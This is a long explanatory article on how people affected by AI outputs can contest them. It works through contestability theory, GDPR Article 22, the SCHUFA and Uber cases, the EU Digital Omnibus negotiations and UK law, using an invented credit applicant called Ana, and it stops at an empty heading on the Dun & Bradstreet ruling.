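# How people affected by an AI output can contest it

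## Who is affected by an AI output, and what contesting it means

Lenders, employers, schools, police forces and welfare agencies use AI systems to judge people. The systems estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, flag exam answers as likely cheating, or match a face on a recording to a face on file. Chatbots also produce statements about named people in answer to other people's questions. Contesting such an output means arguing that it is wrong or unjustified and that whoever is responsible should withdraw or change it. Contestability means that the system and the procedure around it make contesting possible and effective.

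The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions. In 2019, an Australian government discussion paper proposed contestability as one of eight principles for ethical AI. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 public responses to the Australian paper from universities, community organisations, individuals and companies such as Microsoft. The respondents broadly agreed that contestability protects individuals, but disagreed about whether it is a principle in its own right or a means to accountability or fairness.

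### Providers, operators, users and affected people

An AI output can involve up to four parties. The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the system. The operator, known in EU AI law as the "deployer", is the organisation that uses the system and acts on its output. The user is the person who types the query or reads the result, and often works for the operator. The affected person is someone who neither runs nor uses the system but is affected by its output. Researchers often call this person the "decision subject", though the term fits badly when nobody makes a decision.

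Suppose a bank turns down a borrower based on a software-generated score. The loan officer reads the score, but the borrower sees neither the score nor the software.

A ride-hailing driver has the platform's app open all day but is not the user of the software that determines whether the account stays open, because the driver does not run it. Uber's system automatically deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or over low customer ratings, and the drivers lost their income from the platform while they were deactivated, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed the penalty. *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch regulator found no human intervention in the deactivations.

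Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot about a job candidate, and the reply includes a false claim that the candidate was convicted of fraud. The recruiter is the user. The candidate didn't ask the chatbot anything, may never see the reply, and has only the false claim to object to, not a formal decision.

The bank, the platform and the recruiter all wanted the output for their own purposes, and providers build the screens, manuals and feedback buttons for them. The affected person doesn't use the system and experiences only its consequences.

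When the provider and operator are separate organisations, each can claim that the other is responsible. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 real disputes, describes a collective lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants. The plaintiffs alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it only supplied software to employers and made no hiring decisions, but the court rejected this argument.

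The output can also be separate from the decision. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that most so-called decision tools produce a recommendation, which somebody then follows or ignores. In credit scoring, the model estimates the probability of default, and the lender applies a threshold to that estimate to decide whom to refuse. A person who objects may therefore have two things to contest, the estimate and the refusal, which sometimes come from different companies.

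### Ana's refusal

Ana, an invented example, applies to a lender for a loan. The lender buys a score on her from a credit bureau, a company that collects financial data about people and sells estimates of how likely they are to repay. Ana has no contract with the bureau, has never applied to it for anything, and does not know that it has a file on her. Somebody entered her income in that file as much lower than it is. The bureau's model produces a poor score from the file, and the lender, which relies heavily on the score, refuses her the loan.

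The bureau is the provider, the lender is the operator, and the loan officer who reads the score is the user. They may all have acted in good faith, and the model may be a good one that might have scored Ana well if it had been given her true income. Ana knows what she earns better than any of them, but she is the only one who cannot see the income figure they used.

### The six steps of an idealised challenge

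*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an idealised challenge into six steps: the affected person discovers the harm, obtains an explanation, considers whether to object, makes an argument, hears the argument for the other side, and gets a resolution. It describes the exchange as an argument between a stakeholder and the AI system. Ana will have to argue with people at the lender and the bureau instead, because a scoring model can't receive a complaint.

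Finding out that there is something to contest is harder than it looks. Ana knows that the lender turned her down, but the refusal alone doesn't reveal the false income figure she could object to. She also needs to learn that a score played a part, which company produced it, and that there is a way to object. The job candidate in the chatbot example is worse off because they don't even receive a refusal that might prompt them to ask questions.

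Next Ana asks for an explanation of how the output came about. She needs to see the data about her that went into the model, including the income figure, and some indication of how much income affected the result. An explanation such as "Your score was too low" is useless to her, and a general description of how credit models work would not help much more.

Ana then has to decide whether a challenge is worth making. In the idealised process, she weighs the explanation along with any other available evidence, such as documentation or audits of the system. Her best evidence is her own payslip, which shows that the bureau's figure is wrong. But it does not show that she would have got the loan with the right figure, and she may reasonably wonder whether to spend weeks on a dispute when another lender might accept her.

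If Ana goes ahead, she has to tell the bureau that its record is false and tell the lender that it based its refusal on a false record. To do that, she needs a channel at each company and someone there whose job is to read what she sends.

The fifth step is the reply, which involves justification. A justification is an account of why an output is acceptable under some rule or norm. Diakopoulos gives the example of a bank that declines a loan. The explanation might be that the applicant's debts are too high relative to income. The justification might be that lending above that ratio would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy and leave the applicant with unaffordable debt. An applicant can contest the explanation on factual grounds, by arguing that the bank has the ratio wrong, or the justification on normative grounds, by arguing that a norm of fair lending should override the policy.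 Tajouri and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that recipients will accept a decision only if it is justified in their eyes. If the lender answers Ana by defending its cut-off, it hasn't addressed her objection. She needs a reply about her income and a chance to respond to it.

Resolution requires someone with the authority to change the outcome. If the bureau only corrects the file, the refusal still stands. Ana needs a new score from the corrected file and a new decision from the lender, or at least an explanation of why the correction makes no difference.

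Diakopoulos acknowledges that the sequence assumes the challenger has power. It relies on the challenger being entitled to an explanation and an answer, which operators often don't accept. In the disputes that Pi and colleagues traced, institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm or withheld information, and each response led to another round of dispute. The six steps are more useful as a checklist of what has to be in place than as a prediction of how a dispute will unfold.

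### Recourse, justification of a system, and oversight

Contesting an AI output means claiming that an existing output is wrong or unjustified and making a demand of someone who can withdraw or change it. The demand distinguishes contesting from what Pi and colleagues call algorithmic resistance, which means tactics that evade or subvert a system. For example, a driver who learns to trick a platform's software may get more rides, but nobody at the company has to answer for the software's decisions.

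Computer scientists have worked much more on recourse than on contestation. By recourse they mean advice on what a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time. In law the word usually refers to righting a wrong, and the Australian discussion paper used it for avenues of appeal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the applicant believes. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan, and wants to know what to change so that she would repay and the lender would therefore approve her. An applicant who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid, and wants the decision to reflect that. "Increase your income" is ordinary recourse advice, but it makes no sense for Ana, who already earns the money.

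Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the two aims also call for different information. Useful recourse advice concerns things a person can change, for example by doing another internship before the next job application, while evidence of a wrongful decision often concerns things a person cannot easily change, such as race or age. Recourse presumes cooperation, with the applicant taking the decision and the advice on trust, whereas a person who contests a decision has an opponent who may prefer that the error stay hidden.

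Whether an organisation should use a system at all is a separate question. Huang and Grote reserve the word "justification" for this question, whereas both Diakopoulos and Tajouri and colleagues also apply it to single decisions. Justifying a system means showing that it is reliable, fair and legitimate for everyone it will judge. Experts do most of this through testing, auditing and monitoring, and developers and operators bear the burden of proof. In an individual challenge, the affected person bears that burden and has to find the error. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time may be well worth using, but it still gets the other 5 per cent of cases wrong. Even a series of successful individual appeals can leave a discriminatory pattern undetected, because no single applicant sees enough cases to notice it.

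The operator's own staff can also oversee an AI system. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a loan officer who can override a score is a familiar example. This oversight starts inside the organisation and can finish without any input from the person affected. It would probably fail in Ana's case, because a conscientious officer who checked the score against the file would find the same wrong income in both. Staff do matter once someone challenges an output, because they often have to rule on the challenge. Diakopoulos, drawing on work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, says that to do this they need access to the reasons that are supposed to justify the output and the authority to act on those reasons.

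### Narrow and broad contestability

Huang and Grote deliberately define contestability narrowly. Under their definition, a decision is contestable if the person it concerns receives information that can serve "as a basis" for demanding its revocation. "Revocation" here also covers review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. The information has to be compelling, which could mean that it is enough to start a review (the triggering standard) or enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They adopt the triggering standard. The choice matters a good deal for Ana. Her payslip plainly justifies a review, but to meet the overturn standard she would have to show what score her true income would have produced, and only the bureau can calculate that.

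In the broad sense, contestability is a system's openness to human intervention from early design to daily operation. Diakopoulos counts several measures as part of it, including human review of challenges, adequate documentation, ways for similarly affected people to find one another, and a role for stakeholders in the design. Huang and Grote object that this conflates two goals that require different information. The public may need quite different information to judge whether a bureau should deploy a model than an applicant needs to dispute a refusal.

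The objection is fair, but the narrow definition also has gaps. Ana could have perfect evidence and nowhere to send it. Huang and Grote acknowledge this with the phrase "as a basis", which leaves legal safeguards and the like as background conditions. For simplicity, they also assume a fully automated decision about an individual layperson. This excludes cases where a loan officer reads a score and then uses discretion, which they recognise as common and more complicated, and it excludes groups with a shared grievance. The definition also doesn't fit a job candidate whom a chatbot describes falsely, because there is no decision to revoke.

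The broad conception covers more of these situations but is vaguer about the single refusal. A bureau could consult borrowers, publish thorough documentation and monitor its model for bias, and Ana would still not know which income figure it used. The broad conception also stretches the meaning of contesting. People who take part in a design workshop may influence a future system, but they have nothing to contest until it produces an output.

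Lyons and colleagues take a position between the two. They hold that contestability requires not only an explanation but also avenues through which people can choose to contest a decision and processes for reviewing it. This seems the most useful sense for someone in Ana's situation, since it covers both the evidence and the place to take it without treating every question about responsible design as a question about contesting.

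It can also be unclear who does the questioning. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses two nearly identical phrases for different aims. "Designing for contestability" serves expert users, who explore a model interactively and give it feedback so that it supports better decisions. "Designing for contestation" gives the subjects of decisions the means to appeal. An appeal need not involve contact with the model, which would be inappropriate in some settings. This difference is easy to miss when a vendor advertises a "contestable" product. A tool that lets a bureau's analysts probe the scoring model may make the model much more accurate without giving Ana any way to appeal.

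Occasionally the person affected by an AI output is also an expert in the field it concerns. *Conceptualising Contestability*, by Lyons and colleagues, discusses a system that evaluates how psychotherapists conduct therapy. The system's designers intended the psychotherapists to question it. Borrowers, benefit claimants and job applicants are seldom in as good a position to contest an output.

### Grounds for challenge

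Anyone contesting an AI output needs a ground as well as a channel. The ground is the kind of error they allege. Five grounds recur in the literature and in real disputes.

- Wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The record is out of date, or a clerk made a mistake. Ana's complaint is of this kind.
- Wrong inference. Here the data are right and the conclusion is still false. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The pattern behind the prediction is sound in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not carry over to him.
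- Unlawful factor. The output depends on a characteristic that the law forbids the operator to use. The Dutch authorities' algorithm for childcare benefits treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors, as Pi and colleagues report.
- Unacceptable rule. The person accepts the facts and disputes the standard. In 2020 students in the United Kingdom forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that set grades for A-levels, the school-leaving exams. One objection was that it drew on a school's past results, which say little about how an individual pupil would have done.
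- Unfair procedure. The complaint is about how the decision came about or about the lack of any real chance to answer it. A school district in Houston used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and, in a number of cases, to end their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this violated due process, because the company behind the system kept its methods secret and the teachers could not meaningfully challenge the results. Lyons and colleagues use the case to show what an appeal requires.

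Someone who contests an output because the data or the inference was wrong can appeal to the operator's own aim. A lender, for example, aims to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues limit their account to such disputes about belief and see a practical advantage in doing so, because most disagreements end in negotiation and never reach a court. An operator that is sincere about its aim has reason to give way when the evidence is good enough. A person who rejects the rule itself, such as a cheating-detection threshold that allows too many false accusations, cannot appeal to the operator's own standards in the same way and has to rely on an outside norm.

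People also change the grounds of their challenge when they can't pursue the first one. In Idaho, recipients of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, wanted to dispute cuts that a budgeting formula had produced. The state claimed the formula as a trade secret, so they could not see the calculation or show what was wrong with it. They argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. Pi and colleagues report that the recipients won a court order on that ground in 2017 to replace the formula.

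## When EU law gives a right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR is the main provision of EU law for contesting automated decisions. It protects data subjects (the people whose personal data are processed) and imposes duties on controllers (the organisations that decide why and how to process those data). In Ana's case, the credit bureau and the lender are both controllers.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers an AI output only if it is a decision, is based solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. If the output fails any of these conditions, the person affected has no right to contest it under Article 22, even if it is wrong.

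### The prohibition, its exceptions and the safeguards

Paragraph 1 gives the data subject the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has effects of that kind. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. Paragraph 2 then allows such decisions in three situations:

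- Contract. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and a controller.
- Legal authorisation. EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- Explicit consent. The data subject has expressly agreed to it.

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a controller that relies on contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 doesn't mention decisions that a law authorises. For those, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" but lets the legislature choose them. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, includes a right to challenge among the safeguards for automated decisions generally, but recitals are not binding.

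Someone whose benefits are cut by a government computer may therefore have a weaker express right to contest the decision than someone who applies for a loan. National law can fill this gap. Germany's data protection act lets insurers automate some decisions on claims under fixed fee schedules for medical treatment. If an insurer doesn't pay such a claim in full, the claimant can obtain human intervention and contest the result. French law lets public bodies automate many individual decisions but forbids them to decide an administrative appeal by algorithm alone.

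The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to do the initial screening. They also say automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. A bank that employs loan officers would have difficulty showing that automation is necessary, since its own staff could make the decision.

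Consent must be freely given. An applicant who must either tick a box or go without the loan has little choice, so consent is more likely to be valid if the lender offers a human assessment on the same terms to anyone who declines. Paragraph 4 is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, and lets controllers base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under law.

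The GDPR doesn't define contesting. Under Article 12, the controller normally has a month to respond to a request, can sometimes extend this by two months, and generally can't charge a fee. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person submitted. The controller has no duty to reverse the decision.

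The right to contest applies to automated decisions that Article 22 permits. If none of the article's exceptions applies, the decision is unlawful, and the person can complain to a data protection authority or a court that it should not have been automated. They may also be able to claim compensation. But unlawful automation doesn't show that the decision was wrong. If Ana proved that the lender had no right to automate its refusal, she would still have to persuade someone that her income was higher than the figure in her file.

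### Whether a credit score is a decision

The leading case began much like Ana's, when a German lender turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and demanded that it erase entries the applicant considered false. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA. The applicant challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

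The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a bureau's score can itself be an automated decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly profiling. On the score's effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. It concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on its score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

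The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau could treat its score as preparation and would not owe the applicant the information required for an automated decision. The lender might owe that information but generally would not have it, because the bureau had calculated the score. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duties on the bureau, which could fulfil them.

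This also changes who has to answer for Ana's refusal. The bureau can't send her to the lender on the ground that it only sells scores. If the lender draws strongly on the score, the bureau needs its own exception under paragraph 2. It has no contract with Ana, but it could argue that the wording only requires a contract with "a data controller", which the lender is. It might also look for a law that authorises credit scoring. In SCHUFA's case, the Court noted serious doubts about whether the German provision on scoring was compatible with EU law and left the Wiesbaden court to examine it. Whether the bureau can rely on such a law affects Ana's position, because legal authorisation is the one exception that doesn't come with an express right to contest.

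How strongly a lender must draw on a score remains uncertain. A lender that refuses applicants with a low score in "almost all cases" is an easy example, but one that refuses 60 per cent of them after looking at their bank statements is much harder. In response to the judgment, SCHUFA reported that most of its customers regard the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. An applicant cannot check whether this is true of a particular lender, because it depends on how the lender treats thousands of other people.

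Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning outside credit, to software that the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had found that counsellors made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside because the estimate could itself be the decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did. A ranking of job candidates raises the same issue when a recruiter reads only the top twenty applications, because the ranking effectively rejects everyone else, even though nobody does so formally.

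### How much human involvement is enough

"Solely" is the easiest condition for an operator to avoid. The 2018 guidelines reject a literal reading, which would exclude every decision a human touched, even one where an employee only clicked "confirm" on a list of refusals. They require meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

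The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind on 4 April 2023, in three judgments on claims by drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In one of the Uber cases, the company had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had investigated and that two employees had to agree before a deactivation. A district court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

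The appeal court treated Uber's deactivations of these drivers as solely automated because it considered the human role little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what its employees actually contributed in the drivers' cases, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The employees also had not talked to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

What employees do therefore matters more than how many of them approve a decision. One employee who opens the trip records, asks the driver for an explanation and can dismiss a fraud alert has taken part in the decision, but two who just accept the alert have not. The judgment also helps claimants prove their case. A driver can't know what happened in an Uber office, and the court held the gaps in Uber's account against the company. Courts in other countries don't have to follow the Amsterdam court, but they face the same imbalance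 of information.

The timing of human involvement also matters. The engineers who set a threshold are human, but they haven't considered the person who later falls below it. A review that starts only after that person complains is the safeguard that paragraph 3 requires, but it doesn't change the fact that software alone made the original decision.

Some arrangements are hard to classify. Suppose that a lender's software approves strong applications automatically and passes the rest to loan officers. Every refusal then comes from a person, and only the approvals are fully automated. If the officers uphold the software's assessment 99 times in 100, that rate alone doesn't show whether they are rubber-stamping it or whether the software is good and the officers are careful. A court would want to know how long the officers spent on each file, what else they looked at and whether anyone had ever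 criticised them for disagreeing with the software. Whether such reviews catch errors is a separate question from whether they satisfy the law.

### Effects that are "similarly significant"

Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. An automated decision that cancels a contract, denies a housing benefit or refuses someone entry to a country changes that person's legal position. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" covers serious consequences that don't change legal rights. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Ana has no legal right to a loan, so she has to rely on this phrase.

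Under the 2018 guidelines, an effect can count as significant if it is lasting, excludes or discriminates against people, or significantly alters their circumstances, behaviour or choices. Decisions about access to credit, work, education and health care usually qualify, but most targeted advertising does not. The guidelines give the example of a clothing advertisement aimed at women of a certain age in Brussels, which has only a trivial effect. Significance depends partly on how vulnerable the person is, so the same technique could qualify if a company used it to advertise gambling or high-interest loans to someone already in financial trouble.

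Decisions involving small sums can still matter. The Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet case, which is mainly about the information a person can demand, arose because a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month.

Courts have disagreed over which automated decisions significantly affect platform workers. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court did not regard Uber's temporary blocks after a fraud signal as significant, because they had no lasting effect. In a case against Ola, it did find a significant effect where software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides the company considered invalid. On appeal in 2023, the higher court also accepted that automated ride allocation could affect drivers significantly, since it influences what they earn. One allocation may cost a driver only a few euros, but a system that regularly passes over the same driver can do more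 damage over months than a short suspension. A court would miss this if it assessed each output separately.

### The €824,990,000 fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority took a stricter view of temporary blocks when it fined Uber in August 2026. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, brought a collective complaint to the French regulator, CNIL. The complaint involved 171 drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to CNIL, the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

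The new decision covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber broke Article 22 by automatically deactivating drivers, both temporarily and, after persistently low ratings, permanently. It found that Uber also broke Article 13, which sets out what a controller must tell people when it collects their data, by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since ended the practices.

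Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reported the company's defence. Uber said that it used human reviews and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It said fraud suspensions were usually brief and denied ever automating a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, on the grounds that in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings.

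Whether people made every permanent deactivation decision is a question of fact, and if they did, those decisions fall outside Article 22. The short length of the suspensions is relevant to whether their effects were significant. Here the authority's reasoning seems stronger than that of the 2021 district court, because a driver who can't log in loses income at once and doesn't know for how long. The figure of 126 is relevant to the size of the fine but not to whether Uber broke the law, since Article 22 protects each individual. The opportunity to dispute a suspension is a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception permits, so it helps Uber only if an exception applied.

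No court has yet given a final ruling on Uber's appeal. The penalty would be the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or overturn such fines after several years. The fine does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to claim compensation for them.

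Drivers now have a more specific law, the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Member states had to implement the directive by 2 December 2026.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

The Dutch authority acted on the view that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions, but the wording allows another reading. A "right not to be subject" to something could be a right that people have to exercise, like the right to object to direct marketing. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading in 2021. Under it, an operator could automate its decisions until somebody objected.

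Ana doesn't know that the bureau has a file on her, so she can't object to the scoring before it happens. A prohibition would still protect her, and it would let a regulator act against an operator that nobody has complained about.

The structure of the article also supports reading it as a prohibition. Paragraph 2 makes explicit consent one of the few grounds for a lawful automated decision, which would make little sense if the decision were already lawful whenever the person did not object. The 2018 guidelines adopted this interpretation, and in SCHUFA the Court of Justice settled the question for current law by describing paragraph 1 as a prohibition in principle that the person need not invoke individually.

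### The proposed amendment

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the text as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data, privacy and cybersecurity laws. Its version replaced the "right not to be subject" with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects can be based solely on automated processing if one of the conditions applies, and not otherwise. It kept the same conditions but added that a controller could regard automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

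AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, read this as a move away from a general ban. The change of form alone would not have that effect, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the list and binds controllers even if nobody invokes it. The addition to the contract exception matters more in practice. It addresses the objection that a bank with loan officers doesn't need to automate its refusals, which is one of the main obstacles to an ordinary lender using the exception.

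The addition would make it harder for someone in Ana's position to argue that a machine should not have decided on her loan. But it would also make her right to contest the decision clearer, because the safeguards of paragraph 3 apply to decisions under the contract exception.

In negotiations in the Council of the EU, the member states resisted the redrafting, starting with the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, this text appeared to remove all the changes to the structure of Article 22.

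In April, an amendment returned in a milder form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for national delegations, describes a text that keeps the prohibition, the three exceptions and the reference to a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The text moves the Commission's point about contracts from the article to recital 38. A draft of 21 May from the Council of the EU (2026) opens that recital with the data subject's right, then explains that "necessary" does not mean that only a machine could have taken the decision. In a recital, the point would give operators a useful argument and guide courts in interpreting the contract exception, but it would not amend the exception.

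The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June on the fourth draft, records no further changes to the article or the recital. Agreement was due that month, but Germany and several other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the industry association AAVIT. Ambassadors considered a compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. They agreed on a position on 21 October, and the Council announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

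The final round of bargaining was about other subjects. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes stronger protection for trade secrets and a new requirement that the Commission report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate. This suggests that the Council's position kept the June approach to Article 22, which left the prohibition intact and put the clarification about contracts in the recital.

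None of this is law yet, and the present Article 22 applies in full until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a law. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February 2027 and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report by two of its committees, published in June, largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Parliament and the Council so far seem closer to each other on Article 22 than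 either is to the Commission.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now automate significant decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the person consented. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

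The UK has largely given up the rule that some decisions need a human from the start, and relies on people to object afterwards. In return, the safeguards apply to every significant decision that an organisation takes solely by automated means. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This includes decisions that a law authorises, so a benefit claimant has the same express right to contest as a borrower.

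The Act also defines a decision as "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or as a significant effect, so these criteria could change without a new Act of Parliament.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, partly explains the term in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers should have real influence over the outcome and the authority to go against the system's recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation and consider other factors, rather than apply it routinely. The Amsterdam court applied a similar standard.

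UK and EU law may differ more on credit bureaus. The Court of Justice decided SCHUFA after the UK had left the EU, so British courts can take account of it but don't have to follow it. A bureau in the UK therefore has a better chance than one in the EU of persuading a court that only the lender makes decisions.

### Ana and the loan officer's signature

Suppose first that nobody at Ana's lender looks at her application. The bureau sends the score, and the lender's software compares it with a cut-off and refuses her application. The lender has taken a solely automated decision, and refusing credit is a standard example of a significant effect. If the lender relies on the contract exception or on her explicit consent, Ana can demand human intervention, explain that her income is higher than her file shows, and contest the refusal. If it can't rely on either and no law authorises the decision,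 the refusal breaches Article 22. She also has a claim against the bureau under SCHUFA, because the score determined the result.

Suppose a loan officer signs the refusal after seeing the score and a red warning. The officer spends ten seconds on the file and is not allowed to override the result. Under the 2018 guidelines and the Amsterdam judgment, Ana should still have the right to contest the lender's decision because the officer contributed nothing to it, although a literal reading of "solely" would remove that right. She could also still contest the bureau's score, since software produced it alone and the lender draws strongly on it.

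In practice, though, a token signature removes Ana's right whenever nobody checks how the application was reviewed. The refusal letter will probably state that a member of staff assessed it, and Ana can't see that this took only ten seconds. To rely on Article 22, she has to dispute that statement before anyone considers her income. She may need a regulator or a court to obtain the lender's records, and many people would give up at this point.

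Ana's legal position changes if the officer really assesses her case. The officer might read the score alongside her employment history, consider an exception they have the power to grant, and still refuse because the recorded income is too low. The lender's decision would then no longer be solely automated. The bureau's score might still count as an automated decision, depending on how strongly the officer drew on it, but SCHUFA leaves unclear whether it would here. Ana may therefore have no right to contest under Article 22, even though the false figure has harmed her exactly as before, because the "solely automated" condition concerns only whether a person took part.

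She could still use Article 16 of the GDPR to make the bureau correct its record of her income, whoever took the decision, but the lender wouldn't have to reconsider. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, would help her more. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can obtain an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive uses the word "involves" where Article 22 uses "solely", so the lender can't avoid that review by having a person sign the decision.

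## What the affected person must be told

Ana can't contest the income figure in the bureau's file until she knows it is there. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR therefore support the right to contest with a right to information. They set out what controllers must tell people unprompted and what they must disclose on request.

### Notices and access requests

Article 13 applies when a controller collects data directly from the person, as the lender does when Ana fills in its application form. The lender must tell her who it is, why it wants the data and who will receive them. Article 14 applies when a controller gets data from another source, as the bureau does for nearly everything it holds. The bureau must normally inform Ana within a month of obtaining the data and tell her where they came from. It may be exempt if contacting people would take disproportionate effort, or if a law expressly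 provides for it to obtain the data.

An Article 14 notice would have alerted Ana to the file, but it would not necessarily have shown her the mistake. The notice only has to list categories of data, such as "income". To see the figure itself, she has to make an access request under Article 15, which entitles her to a copy of her data and any available information about its source. She can get the figure from the bureau even if a loan officer, rather than an automated system, made the decision.

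Under Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR, a controller that takes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must also disclose that it does so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person. A notice under Article 13 or 14 usually comes before any decision, so it can only describe in general how the system works. A person can make an access request under Article 15 after a refusal, when they want to know what happened in their own case.

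Scholars argued for years about whether the phrase gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that only the non-binding recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached. They also pointed out that Article 15 uses the same words as the articles on advance notices, and concluded that a general description of the system would satisfy it. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed because they held that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest. The Court of Justice didn't settle the matter in SCHUFA, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes, but did so in 2025 in a case about a phone contract.

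### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

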